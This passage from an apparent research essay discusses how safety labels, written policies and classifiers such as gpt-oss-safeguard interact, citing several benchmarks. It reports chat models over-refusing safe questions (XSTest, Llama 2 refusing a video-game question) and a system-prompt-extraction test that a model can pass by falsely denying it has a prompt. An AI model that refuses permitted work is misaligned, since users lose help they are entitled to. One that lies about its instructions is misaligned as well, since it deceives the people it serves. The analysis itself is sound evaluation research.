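The size of the gap in practice depends on how often policies and ordinary judgement disagree. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had a varied group of people in the US rate the safety of 350 conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot. The team removed careless raters, which left 104 people who had each rated every conversation. Their majority verdict differed from a trust-and-safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened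 on 4%.

The experts write guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations, so their labels are probably closer to a company's policy. A model that had learned the crowd's labels perfectly would match the experts on only 66% of these conversations.

Some of this gap may come from the threshold for calling a conversation unsafe. If the crowd ranks conversations much as the experts do but is less willing to call one unsafe, the two would agree more if a conversation counted as unsafe with less than a majority of the crowd's votes. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere disagreement from mistakes and badly designed questions, though with 104 raters per conversation, individual mistakes should mostly cancel out. The conversations were also deliberately provocative, so disagreement is probably rarer in everyday use.

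In the DICES data, the experts were stricter than the public. Chat models can also be stricter than ordinary judgement. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the safe questions with its original system prompt and 14% without it. A safety prompt raised Mistral 7B's full refusals of safe questions from 0.8% to 9.6%. With that prompt, it refused a question about how to blow up a fake hospital in a film.

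These models are old, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current ones. The comparison is still useful because each model's weights, and therefore its concept of harm, stayed the same while its refusals changed. Llama 2 with its system prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that named a safe setting such as a video game. It usually recognised the setting and refused anyway. Asked how to kill someone in Call of Duty, it said it couldn't give such advice "whether in a video game or in real life".

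XSTest counts every refusal of a safe question as a mistake, which suits a general assistant. But a children's service might reasonably decline to answer "What is LSD?", one of the safe questions, so a perfect score would not be the right goal for every policy.

### How much of a policy can one principle replace?

A model trained on a broad principle can still learn to recognise specific harms. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments with Anthropic's models, a preference model trained on the general principle of doing what is best for humanity recognised ordinary harms, such as toxicity or illegal advice, better than one trained on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. None of the first model's training labels were specifically about these harms.

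Kundu and colleagues then used preference models to train chat models. One learned from the general principle and human ratings of helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged it nearly as harmless as a model trained on a longer list of principles about harm.

However, the tests favoured the general principle, because the comparisons of ordinary harm left out pairs of answers that crowdworkers disagreed on. A policy is most likely to differ from common opinion on those pairs. The general principle did worst on whether an AI should insist on an identity of its own. Preference models using it chose the intended answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has less to do with the good of humanity. Whether an assistant may claim an identity is largely its developer's choice, and a broad concept of harm would probably not capture that choice.

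Even the ranking of models by harmlessness depended on whether evasive answers were penalised. The researchers told crowdworkers to penalise them when both answers were harmless. Under this rule, a chat model trained on the general principle without helpfulness ratings eventually became less harmless than the other two models, although it was the most harmless of the three by an automatic score without the penalty.

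Kundu and colleagues conclude that specific principles still give finer control over particular harms. They also warn that a general principle leaves interpretation to the model, and that this interpretation will vary with culture, language and pretraining data. A company that relies on a general principle therefore adopts the model's interpretation of harm without having reviewed it.

### Does truth escape the problem?

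Whether a statement is true doesn't depend on who writes the rules. For example, an assistant's statement about the usual dose of a painkiller is correct or incorrect regardless of which company runs the service. All three companies could use the same truth labels, and a perfect truth probe would score 100% for each of them.

An honest assistant must decide what to disclose as well as judge whether statements are true. Suppose a patient asks whether a medicine will relieve her pain. "Yes" and "Yes, but it often causes drowsiness" may both be true, in which case a truth probe would classify both as true. A clinical policy might require the warning, while a general assistant's policy might leave it out unless the user asks about side effects.

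A policy sometimes requires secrecy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which a user tries to extract the system prompt, and the model passes if it keeps the text secret. It could pass by declining to answer or by denying that it has a system prompt. A truth probe might detect the denial, because it is false, but the probe can't be used to determine whether the model should have kept the prompt secret.

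The argument therefore works for truthfulness and for the part of honesty that forbids saying what one believes to be false, but not for duties to volunteer or withhold information. Labels that penalise an answer for leaving something out teach the model a disclosure policy as well as indicating what is true.

### Pointing at harm and teaching the exceptions

Labels that follow a harmlessness policy must both point the student model to the concept of harm, which it may already have, and teach it the policy's exceptions, which it may never have encountered.

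Exceptions can require many more labels than the roughly 230 that are enough to pick one concept out of 1,000 ordinary rivals. Suppose the labels are again 70% accurate with random errors, and a policy separately allows or declines 30 kinds of request, each making up 1% of traffic. By the same kind of bound, about 7,700 labels on randomly chosen requests are enough to get all 30 right with 95% confidence. If the supervisor labels only those 30 kinds, in equal numbers, about 2,200 labels are enough.

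A supervisor's ignorance also does more damage here. When a weak supervisor mislabels a plainly harmful request, the student may correct the mistake because it understands harm better. When the supervisor forgets that the clinical tool declines political messages, the student can't correct the label because it doesn't know the rule any better. It can sometimes infer an exception from the purpose of the service, but not an arbitrary one.

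Methods that help a student overrule its supervisor could make this worse. Burns and colleagues' confidence loss treats a correct label for an exception the same as a supervisor's mistake. If a political message is correctly labelled "decline" but the student leans towards "allow", the loss can push the student towards breaking the policy.

The weak-to-strong experiments don't score a policy's exceptions separately from ordinary harm, so we can't tell how much the exceptions contribute to the low PGR on preferences. If they contribute a lot, PGR should be low on the exceptions, but on the other cases it should be close to its level on ordinary language tasks.

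### Putting the policy in the prompt

A developer could write the exceptions in the prompt instead of teaching them through labels. The developer would then need labels only to train the model to apply whichever policy it receives, and one model could serve all three companies.

Developers traditionally train a safety classifier on thousands of labelled examples without showing it the policy, so it has to infer the policy from the labels (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) counts Meta's Llama Guard series among the classifiers built around a fixed list of risks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a written policy and a piece of content as input, and return a verdict with their reasoning.

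*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this is useful. A health company wants its assistant to explain general wellness but never to diagnose or prescribe. A classifier trained to block medical questions may block the wellness advice too, and changing that would require new training data. In the paper's system, one copy of a language model argues that an answer breaks the rules, another defends the answer, and a third gives the verdict. All three work from passages retrieved from the policy.

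With Llama 3 70B, this system averaged 86% accuracy on eight safety benchmarks, the same as a generic judge that used the same model to reason about each case. We would expect this if the benchmarks mostly test ordinary harm. With a policy on Wikipedia vandalism instead of the safety documents, the system was 90% accurate on 100 edits, half of which were vandalism. But vandalism is a familiar idea, so the model may have relied partly on its own concept of it.

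Applying several policies at once is harder. OpenAI counted a model as correct only if it classified a text correctly under every policy in the prompt. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did this for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the model it was finetuned from. OpenAI's internal classifier reached 52.2%. These scores are low partly because the test is strict. A model with 90% accuracy on each of seven policies would score 48% if its errors were independent. The 14-point gain from finetuning suggests that applying a written policy is a skill that training can improve.

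Zhang and colleagues tested how models handle exceptions. They paired 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty, and asked models to list every rule each conversation broke. At the easiest level, models can judge each rule separately. The middle level adds exceptions that can waive a rule and conditions that can tighten one. The hardest level expresses a similar structure in invented terms, so models can't rely on familiar ideas of harm. The table shows how often a model's list was exactly right.

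| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 16.1 | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| In invented terms | 33.0 | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

An exact match also gets harder as policies get longer. If errors on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5's scores would correspond to about 96% accuracy per rule at the first two levels and 94% at the third. Its drop from 54.0% to 35.3% could therefore come mostly from the number of rules. Errors in the labels may also contribute, since language models wrote and checked the test, and experts reviewed only a sample.

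At the middle level, exceptions make up about a fifth of the rules but were the largest source of errors for most models. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit it, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't apply. The last column suggests that smaller models struggle mainly to find and combine the relevant rules. When the researchers gave gpt-oss-safeguard-120b one rule at a time, with the related parts of the policy already organised, its score at the middle level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%.

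Later systems address parts of this problem. *Jev-Guard* (2026) first selects the relevant policy from an editable tree and then classifies the content under it. Its reported accuracy is 93.1% for selecting the policy and 93.7% for the safety verdicts. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a rule's label takes its meaning only from the text of the current policy. Its 4-billion-parameter model reached 89.3% accuracy on one benchmark of custom policies and 71.8% on another.

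Labels are still useful alongside a written policy because they can settle borderline cases that the text leaves open. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Internally, OpenAI combines the two approaches, using small, fast classifiers to find content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and a slower model to judge that content against the policy. The classifiers select content by subject rather than by harm. This matters because a harm filter would let through all three disputed requests in the children's service.

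Even when the policy is in the prompt, the model's ordinary concept of harm can still compete with it, as toxicity did when Canavan and colleagues asked about sexual explicitness. Training on the same content labelled under different policies could reduce this competition. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier whose developers add counterfactual labels of this kind, and whose users can narrow, extend or replace the rules. In the example of the three services, a model that ignores the policy can match at most two thirds of the labels on the disputed requests, so a model must use the policy to match more.
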